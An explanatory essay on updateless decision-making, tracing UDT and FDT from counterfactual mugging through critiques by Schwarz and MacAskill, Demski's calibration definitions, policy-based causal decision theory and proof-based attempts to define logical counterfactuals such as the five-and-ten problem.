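# Whether updateless decision-making will last without a theory of logical counterfactuals

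## What updatelessness is and what it would mean for it to last

Updatelessness is an idea in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. In most theories, an agent updates its beliefs as it learns things, then picks the act that looks best by the updated beliefs. An updateless agent instead picks the plan that looks best by the beliefs it held before its observations, then does what that plan prescribes for its current situation, even when that means a certain loss. The idea took shape in 2009 on the internet forum LessWrong, among people wondering how to program an artificial agent's decisions. It became known through two theories, updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Both depend on a kind of "what if" claim that nobody has managed to define.

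### Counterfactual mugging

In the standard thought experiment, Omega, an honest being who is very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and if so gives the agent $1,000. The agent knows all this. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the money.

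A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent only has a decision to make on heads, so there are two policies to compare, paying on heads and refusing on heads. The agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it holds before making the observations, gives each side of the coin one half. Under the prior, the paying policy is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, and the refusing policy is worth $0. Once the agent has seen heads and updated, the tails term drops out of the sum, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

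Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is sometimes wrong. If its prediction is right with probability *q*, the paying policy is worth −$50 + $500*q*, and the refusing policy is worth $500(1 − *q*), because Omega sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is better whenever *q* is above 0.55.

Agents who follow either of the two leading decision theories refuse to pay. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it causes, and once the agent sees heads, handing over $100 causes only the loss of $100. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what it is evidence for, and once the agent has seen the coin, paying is evidence only of that loss. (Both verdicts assume the agent is sure it isn't a simulation running inside Omega's prediction.) Yet both agents would have signed a binding contract to pay if offered one early enough. The CDT agent has to sign before Omega examines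 it, because afterwards it thinks it can't affect the prediction. The EDT agent will sign at any time until it sees the coin. An updateless agent pays without a contract, because it does what it would have wanted to commit to.

The puzzle comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), where the stakes are $100 against $10,000 and a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it had no chance to commit, and Omega will never come back. He even asked readers to suppose that the coin falls the same way in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, so that hardly anyone anywhere collects the prize.

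That makes it a harsher case than Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle where a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. An agent who leaves the $1,000 usually gets the $1,000,000. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays gets nothing in return, and the whole gain goes to a version of the agent who saw the coin land the other way. LessWrong's wiki entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* calls the Newcomb kind of updatelessness "all-upside" and the mugging kind "mixed-upside". A reader can accept all-upside updatelessness without accepting the mixed-upside kind.

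### From a forum puzzle to two theories

Nesov posted his puzzle in March 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had started LessWrong the month before, had been alluding to a "timeless decision theory" (TDT) without publishing it. Wei Dai saw little hope that TDT would appear soon, so that August he combined ideas from the forum with some of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). This was the first statement of UDT, although the *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post doesn't use the name.

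Dai asked the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm. The algorithm receives an input, which contains all its memories and sense data, and must return an output. The world is a program, or one of several possible programs, that calls the algorithm at some point as it runs. For each output it might return, the algorithm estimates how the world-programs would run if it returned that output. It then picks the output whose results rank highest by its preferences. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities for these estimates, and acknowledged that how to build one was an unsolved problem.

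Yudkowsky answered six days later with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). He proposed that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever else that computation is running. He compared this to two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on one knows that the other shows the same number, though no signal has passed between them. A TDT agent still chose one action at a time, based on what it currently knew, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that Nesov and Dai's updateless theory might have solved a problem his own had left open. In a longer report, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), he argued that CDT and EDT agents able to rewrite themselves would choose to imitate TDT on a large class of problems.

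FDT is the later descendant, and academic philosophers are more likely to have encountered it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" When an FDT agent learns something new, it still considers the worlds in which it would have learned something else. The observation only determines which of the function's outputs it is choosing. The paper's formulas rank single actions, but a footnote adds that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranks whole policies, a difference that matters in some problems with several agents.

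### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Dai produced two versions of his theory, and the step from one to the other separates two things that are easy to run together. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write both compactly. Let *o* be an observation, *A*ₒ the set of actions available after it, π a policy, and π* the policy the agent in fact follows. Let *u* be utility, a number for how good an outcome is, and let E with the subscript *p* be the expected value under the prior *p*. UDT 1.0 is then:

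$$\pi^*(o) := \operatorname{argmax}_{a \in A_o} \; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

After observing *o*, an updateless agent takes the action with the highest expected utility under its prior, supposing that this action is its response to *o*. An EDT agent would also condition on having observed *o*. Because the updateless agent does not, its expected utility calculation in counterfactual mugging still includes the tails case.

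An updateless agent still uses evidence, because a good policy gives different responses to different observations. Dai showed this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an algorithm states the probability that the next ball is red, and a standard scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best policy according to the prior is to answer with the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, so after one red ball the answer is 4/9. An ordinary Bayesian, who revises probabilities after each draw, gives the same answers. Updatelessness makes a difference only when what the agent would do in one situation affects the outcome in another.

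Dai found a flaw in UDT 1.0 within a few months. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with two buttons. An experimenter asks the agent to press red or green, wipes its memory of the press, tells it this is the second round, and asks again. Pressing green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and one of each earns nothing. The agent remembers these rules throughout.

Pressing green twice is best, but UDT 1.0 optimises each response separately, using its beliefs about the other press. Suppose the prior gives probability *r* to the other press being red and treats the two presses as unrelated. Green is then worth $10(1 − *r*) and red is worth $5*r*, so the agent presses red whenever *r* exceeds two thirds. It reasons the same way in the other round, so it presses red both times and gets $5. Its belief that the other press would probably be red is therefore correct. This failure occurs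 only if the agent can tell the two rounds apart. If the experimenter didn't say which round it was, a single response would cover both presses and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

Dai's repair, published in February 2010, was to optimise the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* := \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big)$$

Here Π is the set of all policies. This is UDT 1.1. With two buttons and two rounds there are four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent takes the first. McAllister compares the two versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, and the only real difference is in the mathematical intuition. In UDT 1.0 it gives the probability of a course of events given one input and one output, and in UDT 1.1 given a complete input-output mapping. UDT 1.1 takes much more computation in practice, because the number of policies grows exponentially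 with the number of possible observations, and with two actions and thirty observations there are already over a billion.

A different example shows that better beliefs about oneself would not have fixed UDT 1.0. Two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, must each choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. If copy 1 supposes that copy 2 would make the same choice it does, both options look worthless. If it supposes that copy 2 would make the opposite choice, both options look equally good, so it breaks the tie by some fixed rule, say by picking A, and copy 2 follows the same rule and picks A too. An agent that compares whole policies finds two that win ("1 takes A, 2 takes B" and the reverse), breaks the tie once, and both copies follow the chosen policy. Choosing policies therefore removes some of the need to know what one's other selves would do if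 one acted differently, but it doesn't settle what other agents would do.

### Four ingredients

Four separate commitments sit inside UDT 1.1, and a person can hold some without the others.

Policy selection means choosing among whole policies instead of one action at a time, and it is distinct from updatelessness. UDT 1.0 is updateless but does not select policies. Someone who draws up a contingency plan each morning, using everything learned up to then, selects policies and still updates.

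Another is empirical updatelessness, which means not updating on observed facts about the world, such as how a coin landed. It is why the agent pays the $100. It comes in degrees, since an agent might update on some kinds of fact but not others.

Logical updatelessness treats the results of reasoning the same way. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for $100 if the digit is even and rewarding would-be payers if it is odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit, and has no reason to think Omega chose it to cheat the agent, assigns each case a probability of one half, so the expected value of a policy of paying is again $450. A logically updateless agent still pays after computing the digit and finding that it is even. This is harder to accept than paying after a coin flip, because the digit could never have been odd, and any agent that reasons has to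 use the results of some calculations.

The last is the logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output it does not give. UDT and FDT need such claims because other parties may respond to the agent's decision procedure itself. To weigh refusing against paying, the agent has to ask what Omega would predict if the agent's procedure returned "refuse". If the procedure in fact returns "pay", it does so by logical necessity, and its returning "refuse" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling something other than 7336. Conditional probability doesn't help an agent that is already certain of its own output, since conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They assume the agent is given a graph of how each logical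 fact affects everything else, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to construct one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the supposition must be impossible, when the agent could suppose itself to be the kind of agent who chooses differently, and such agents can exist. Researchers have proposed several definitions of logical counterfactuals, but none has won acceptance.

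The last ingredient is separable from policy selection. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) treats the two as separate insights behind UDT and shows what happens when an agent has only one of them. In its example, an agent trades on the stock market, and a researcher can predict the agent from its source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day. Being cautious, the researcher releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released pays, because $100 million is the smaller loss, and so it invites the attack. If the agent instead ranks whole policies by their causal effects, ordinary causal reasoning is enough to prevent the attack. The agent chooses never to pay, and the researcher foresees this and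 does not release the virus.

It stops being enough if the researcher copied the agent's original code before the agent had any chance to commit itself. The updateless CDT agent believes that nothing it does now affects what that copy shows, so it pays. Soares and Fallenstein's version of the prisoner's dilemma shows the dependence more plainly. Two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The programs observe nothing before choosing, so a policy is just an action and being updateless changes nothing. If the other program cooperates with probability *p*, whatever this one does, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1. To favour cooperation, an agent must treat the two choices as linked, either through a logical counterfactual or through the evidential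 reasoning that EDT already allows.

### Three tests

Whether updatelessness will outlive the theory that introduced it depends on three tests, and the four ingredients may not all do equally well on them.

It should be possible to state what updatelessness is without a theory of logical counterfactuals. The $450 figure came from a story whose rules specify how Omega's payment depends on the agent's policy. Given that dependence, the prior and a list of policies, the figure follows by arithmetic. The difficulty arises when the agent must work out for itself how other people's behaviour depends on its policy. An ingredient of the idea therefore passes the test if its meaning is clear once the dependence is given, as it is in the rules of a game, and fails if every precise statement of it contains an undefined counterfactual.

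If updatelessness is to last, people who reject the full theory should still find a use for it. Continued enthusiasm among those who invented UDT or FDT is weak evidence, since they may be hoping that someone will supply the missing theory of logical counterfactuals. Stronger evidence would be someone who thinks FDT is mistaken, or has never heard of it, ranking policies by a prior because a problem requires it.

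The idea should also add something new. Soares and Fallenstein name as forerunners David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for deciding by overall policy, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004. They also mention Christopher Meacham, who proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010, the year after Dai's first post. Long before LessWrong existed, game theorists were comparing complete strategies from the standpoint of a player who has yet to see any cards. Policy selection could pass the other two tests easily and still do poorly on this one, because a method that everybody can state and many people use may be one they already had.

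## Evidence from test cases: should one choose acts or policies?

Philosophers have mostly argued about updatelessness through small invented cases. They fix the rules, work out what each theory recommends, and ask whether a rational agent would do that. The rules determine the payoffs, but people still disagree about what they show.

### Two cases where planning pays

Transparent Newcomb is Newcomb's problem with see-through boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the small one. When CDT and EDT agents see the million, they take both boxes, because adding the small box gets them $1,000 more. An FDT agent in the same position takes only the large box.

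Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and an agent that finds the large box empty takes the $1,000. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A policy of always taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000. First, as in counterfactual mugging, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves in advance if they could. Second, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, although a rational agent should never expect information to make it worse off. Third, FDT agents get more money. Yudkowsky and Soares think this third argument gives the other two their force.

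The second case comes from *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a LessWrong post. Someone clones a deterministic agent, randomly makes one copy the guard and the other the inmate, and has them play a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy learns only its own role before choosing.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
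| Inmate defects | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

According to the post, FDT agents defect. The formula in the FDT paper has the agent choose its decision function's output for one observation, here "I am the guard". The output for "I am the inmate" is separate, so the guard treats the inmate's choice as fixed and gains 2 or 4 points by defecting. The inmate reasons the same way, and they end up with 0 and −1. An agent that knew the game was coming would rather cooperate in both roles, so an FDT agent choosing how to make its future decisions would not choose FDT. A reader, Menotim, pointed out that the version of FDT that ranks whole policies avoids this problem, and the post's author agreed. Before chance assigns the roles, cooperating in both has an expected value of 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for cooperating in only one and −0.5 for always defecting.

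In both cases, the agent gains by following the plan that looked best beforehand, so policy selection deserves credit in a loose sense. But the gain depends more on using the prior than on ranking whole policies. Suppose an agent updates first and then ranks policies. After seeing the million, it prefers the policy that earns the most given a full box, so it takes both boxes. After learning that it is the guard, it prefers "guard defects, inmate cooperates", which gives a guard 6. The inmate prefers the reverse, so both defect.

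An agent that chooses one response at a time but judges it by the prior leaves the $1,000, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that ranking policies instead of acts changes nothing in their paper's cases. The agent also cooperates as guard, because it was equally likely to be the inmate facing that guard. If the inmate cooperates with probability *c*, the guard's cooperation is worth ½(1 + 6*c*) under the prior and its defection ½(2*c* − 1), so cooperation is better whatever *c* is. The post is meant to assume an updateless FDT, but its guard counts only the guard's payoff, which amounts to updating on the role. The two-button game, in which UDT 1.0 gets stuck on red, is better evidence that an agent needs to compare whole policies.

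### The right act and the best agent to build

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that people who leave the $1,000 mostly end up richer, but denies that someone who can see the million should therefore leave the $1,000. In his example, a blackmailer threatens to ruin the agent unless it pays $1. The blackmailer is very good but not perfect at predicting who will pay, and the agent will never be in this position again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, since the blackmail has already happened.

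Among agents facing the same choice, the CDT agent does better, since it pays $1 to avoid ruin and takes both boxes. The FDT agent often does better over whole lifetimes, when the comparison includes which choices each agent gets to face. Schwarz thinks the lifetime comparison is about what kind of agent to build, and he doubts that FDT is always the answer even to that, since someone might punish FDT agents for being FDT agents. An engineer could also keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate with it.

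William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) makes the same separation using terms from moral philosophy. It distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right, from a decision procedure, the method one follows in practice. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but players pursue it by following rules such as not bringing the queen out early. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria for acts and FDT mostly as advice about which procedure to run, so he thinks it odd to compare them as rivals. He prefers a "global" CDT that assesses acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. On this view, defecting can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

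MacAskill's best-known example is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent takes it. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying she predicted the agent would take Right and so put the bomb in Left. There is nobody else in the universe, and nobody will ever predict the agent again. An FDT agent takes Left, reasoning that if its algorithm returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there. This violates Guaranteed Payoffs, MacAskill's principle that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

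Some objections to FDT don't apply to updatelessness. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably not exist, so, following FDT, he has them. The problem comes from imagining a different FDT output for both father and son. A man who weighed only the effects of his own policy would have no reason to consider his father's choice.

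### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers were arguing about plans and later temptations well before FDT. Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case illustrates the main positions. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift for $1,000, payable in the city. Being left behind would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing more by paying.

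A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It knows that it would keep the money, so it can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves it behind. It is still dynamically consistent, meaning that it does what it planned, because it never adopts a plan that it would later want to abandon. It would also willingly pay for a contract that forced it to hand over the $1,000. So critics of updating can't base their argument on dynamic consistency. They can only argue that the sophisticated chooser dies, while the agent that pays survives.

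Edward McClennen defended the alternative, resolute choice, in a 1990 book on dynamic choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best as a whole and carries it out because it adopted it, even when a fresh calculation would favour something else, so it pays the driver. Resolute choice is weaker than updatelessness because it requires the agent to have actually adopted the plan at an earlier time. An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging even though it never adopted a plan to do so.

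David Gauthier set a tighter limit: an agent should go through with a plan only while it can expect to do better by doing so than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test, since being $1,000 poorer is better than being dead. The plan to leave $1,000 beside a million also passes, since without it the agent would probably have found an empty box. The plan to take Left in Bomb fails, because without it the agent would have lost only $100. The plan to pay Omega after heads fails too. Gauthier's test therefore offers a principled way to accept the policy in most all-upside cases and refuse it in the mixed-upside ones.

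A theory can also be judged by whether an agent using it to choose among decision theories would choose that same theory. Brian Skyrms, Christopher Meacham and Richard Pettigrew have discussed requirements of this kind, and the tiling results of Demski and colleagues concern a close relative. CDT fails the test, because a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would start leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb problems where the prediction had not yet been made, but would keep taking both boxes where it had. Meacham thinks it regrettable if a theory's followers act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act, but Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't fault a theory because an agent following it cannot bind itself. The requirement isn't neutral between choosing acts and choosing policies, since someone who wants a criterion for acts need not care whether it would be good to install in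 an agent. Whether a theory passes also depends on the agent's surroundings. MacAskill remarks, for example, that nobody should want to be an FDT agent in a world that burns FDT agents at the stake.

### How does an agent get into the problem?

Abram Demski replied in the comments under MacAskill's critique that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he called the construction. The construction of Bomb includes the predictor and her error rate, so it supplies a prior, and under that prior a policy of taking Left does better. Demski also said that UDT is optimal in the sense that it gets the highest expected utility by its own prior. He said this makes perfect sense without any logical counterfactuals for a single-player game drawn as a tree of possible moves, but he did not extend the claim to games with several players or to uncertainty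 about logic.

MacAskill had already objected to scoring by the prior. He argued that someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should not order avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever sandwich turns out to taste better. Updating would give the same answer, as it does with Dai's urn.

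*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, contains an earlier version of this idea and a response to it. An anonymous correspondent agreed that such problems need more detail, and guessed that game theorists would get the right answer once they had that detail. On that view, FDT only clarifies ambiguous games so that standard methods can solve them.

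In 2026 Demski turned the construction into a set of definitions. A decision-point is a state of belief together with the available actions, and a decision procedure maps decision-points to actions. A decision problem is a function, possibly a random one, that maps a decision procedure to a world and a utility. Its result can depend on what the procedure outputs at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but not on the procedure's code. Schwarz's agent, already facing the blackmailer, is at a decision-point. A decision problem in Demski's sense must also specify how the blackmailer picks victims.

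This makes it possible to run a procedure through a problem and check whether its beliefs match what happens. If they do, the problem is calibrated for that procedure. Demski offers two versions of the test:

- Observation calibration compares the agent's beliefs after an observation with the worlds where it really makes that observation.
- Subjective-state calibration compares them with every occasion on which the problem consults the agent in that state of belief, including occasions inside a predictor's model.

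Transparent Newcomb is observation-calibrated for any decision procedure. If a CDT agent faces a perfect predictor, for example, the predictor works out that the agent would take both boxes and leaves the large one empty, and the agent correctly believes that it sees an empty box. The problem still fails the subjective-state test, because the agent in the predictor's model falsely believed that the large box held a million dollars. Fixing this requires that the agent know only that the box appears full and assign the right probability to being inside the predictor's model. An agent with those beliefs can update on everything it sees and still have a reason to leave the $1,000, because its choice may determine whether the predictor fills the box.

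Smoking Lesion fails in a different way. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it lung cancer, while 1% of people without the lesion get the disease. Smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The usual view is that a CDT agent smokes and an EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. FDT agents smoke too, since the lesion isn't a prediction of anyone's reasoning. But CDT agents smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so among them smoking is no evidence of it. A CDT agent that knows this can't believe that the statistics apply to itself. The tickle defence of EDT starts from a related observation, that an agent who has already noticed its craving learns nothing more about the lesion from deciding to smoke. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that this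 defence works when one models rational deliberation properly. If so, the standard counterexample to EDT depends on agents with false or incomplete beliefs about themselves.

David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, resisted requirements of this sort because he wanted decision theory to advise agents who are slightly irrational about themselves. Demski replies that a designer wouldn't introduce such flaws on purpose. But he grants that real agents are often badly miscalibrated and that a full treatment would need a theory of how they learn.

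If one accepts observation calibration and scores procedures by their average utility, UDT is optimal, and it pays in counterfactual mugging. Demski concedes that the decision problem does not include a prior, so UDT has to get one from elsewhere, whereas CDT and EDT need only what is in the decision-point (including causal information, for CDT). Each problem has an optimal updateless procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. What the prior should contain, such as which mathematical truths, remains an open question.

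The definitions also don't refute Schwarz or MacAskill, because anyone who scores procedures by their average is already asking the engineer's question. Demski argues separately for asking it. He says that an agent's decisions normally serve a shared purpose, and that good advice should not set them against each other. But he allows that an agent might care about what happens in whichever world turns out to be real, and such an agent could refuse Omega without conflicting with itself.

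### Choosing policies with ordinary causation

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford philosophy thesis, tries to keep the policies and drop the logical counterfactuals. The result is policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT). Barnett draws a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent's policy appears in it as a physical thing, such as source code, with one arrow to the agent's act and another to the predictor's prediction. A CDT agent imagines changing the act, which leaves the prediction alone. A PCDT agent imagines changing the policy and follows both arrows:

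$$EU_{\text{PCDT}}(a) = \sum_{o} P\big(o \mid do(\text{policy} = \pi_a)\big)\, U(o)$$

Here πₐ is the policy of taking act *a* in the problem at hand, *o* ranges over outcomes, and *U* is utility. The *do* marks an intervention, in which the agent sets the policy in its model without inferring anything about what caused it. A PCDT agent leaves the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb. It smokes in Smoking Lesion because its policy doesn't cause the lesion, whereas an agent that ranked policies by evidence might abstain. Barnett also disputes Soares and Fallenstein's claim that causal reasoning fails once the researcher with the virus has copied the agent's code, on the grounds that the original code is the policy and causes what the copy does.

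That answer depends on where in time the policy is located. Barnett locates it in the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, which has an odd consequence for twins. Suppose a professor writes a full algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build it. The whiteboard is the common cause of both agents, and they cooperate. If the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory" and the students happen to build the same one, neither agent's policy causes the other's behaviour, so both defect. FDT's logical dependence would connect the agents in the second case too, since the two programs are the same in both cases.

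Barnett raises other difficulties, including one based on an idea from Hilary Greaves, who supervised the thesis. A gym membership is worth $550 to the agent and costs $600, or $500 for anyone who preregistered last year. The best overall plan was to preregister and then join, but the agent doesn't remember whether it preregistered. If the probability that it did is *p*, joining is worth 100*p* − 50 dollars, so it should join only when *p* is at least one half. PCDT gives this answer only if a policy covers just the present act and last year's act is treated as outside the agent's control, which a critic could call ad hoc.

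It is also unclear whether the lesion is part of a smoker's policy or only influences it, and Barnett calls the line between the two worryingly arbitrary. Finally, PCDT agents ignore whatever they observe between the policy's origin and the act, so they pay in counterfactual mugging. Barnett finds no compelling argument for paying in that case, but defends the general rule because the hitchhiker needs it to get out of the desert.

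### How much can intuitions settle?

The hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb have the same structure. The driver and the predictor each provide a benefit worth $1,000,000 if they predict that the agent will later give up $1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes in transparent Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the desert is vivid in one story and the cash in the other, and because cheating a rescuer feels like a betrayal. An intuition that differs between cases with the same structure is weak evidence about rationality. The same inconsistency weakens the intuitive support for Guaranteed Payoffs, which implies that a hitchhiker who has reached the city should not pay, since he is certain of both payoffs and loses $1,000 by paying.

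Bomb draws a stronger reaction, but its numbers are beyond anyone's experience. A policy of taking Left does better under the prior unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. The verdict also depends on what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw, a question a commenter raised under MacAskill's post. If it saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one, so an updateless agent facing the bomb takes Right like everybody else. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 post, removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing exactly this bomb. The updateless agent takes Left and burns only under that stipulation.

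Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises, and the later cases have not supplied such premises. There is much more agreement about what kind of agent to be before the predictor makes its prediction, and this agreement does not require a theory of logical counterfactuals. Schwarz grants that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT, and MacAskill's global CDT can recommend being a cooperator. Even James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT whom Barnett discusses, thinks it is rational to become a one-boxer if one knows a Newcomb problem is coming.

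## Attempts to define logical counterfactuals, and what depends on them

Someone choosing which agent to build can put several agents into the same problem and compare how they do. The agent itself can't do this, because it is one program that will give one output, and it has to work out what would happen if it gave a different one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that this difference is why correct counterfactuals look easy to write down from outside. Someone who states a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", so they can say what each agent would bring about, but an agent inside the world can't observe how the world depends on it.

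Ordinary logic doesn't help, because it lets anything follow from a false statement. Yet some impossible suppositions seem to have definite consequences. P = NP is the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and if it were true, much of the internet's encryption would fail. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, note that this would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP. But ordinary logic would then equally allow the conclusion that the encryption holds. A theory of logical counterfactuals has to explain why the first conclusion is right and the second is wrong.

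### Proof search and the five-and-ten problem

One approach is to let the agent search for proofs about what each action leads to. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong even in a very simple decision. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent and the world are both programs that can refer to each other's source code, and the world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

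No such proof ought to exist, but one does, thanks to Löb's theorem. Take a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. The theorem says that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds a proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
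2. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. The second half of P is therefore true as well, since an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can prove this, because steps 1 to 3 only involve reading the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes $5 because it has proved that taking $10 would bring it nothing. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step is valid. The conclusion is true only because the agent takes $5, so more thinking won't correct the mistake.

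A better-designed search avoids this trap. Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether PA proves that some action leads there, and it takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, it finds no proof that either action earns 3 points, because the two programs always match. It then finds a proof that cooperating earns 2, and cooperates. It doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because the proof already accounts for the copy.

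Yet the same algorithm can fail when it assesses a different program. Suppose a program can pick High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and its code always picks Low. PA proves that the program doesn't pick Med, so PA also proves "if it picks Med, it gets 3". If the algorithm checks Med before High, it names Med as the program's best action.

If the algorithm, when assessing itself, proved that it won't take some action, it would take that action or another one that provably gets the best outcome. If PA is consistent, the algorithm therefore gets the best outcome that it can prove is attainable. Designers can also add this protection directly with the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take.

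Even so, proof-based UDT needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether a search will ever end. It also needs outcomes that Peano arithmetic can prove, which is a problem when chance is involved or when other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of a good choice and concede that it isn't practical.

### Who draws FDT's graph?

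FDT replaces proofs with a diagram. Where a CDT agent intervenes on its act, an FDT agent intervenes on a node for the output of its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider something more general, an operator that takes any logical sentence and revises the agent's probabilities as though the sentence were true. It would tell the agent, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They can't define that operator, so they make the graph an input:

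$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) := \operatorname{argmax}_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a)\big)$$

Here *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* the graph, *x* the observation and *V* the value of the outcome. The underlined letters refer to variables inside the agent's own model.

CDT needs a graph too, but Judea Pearl has explained how to work out causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure his framework can handle logical dependence at all.

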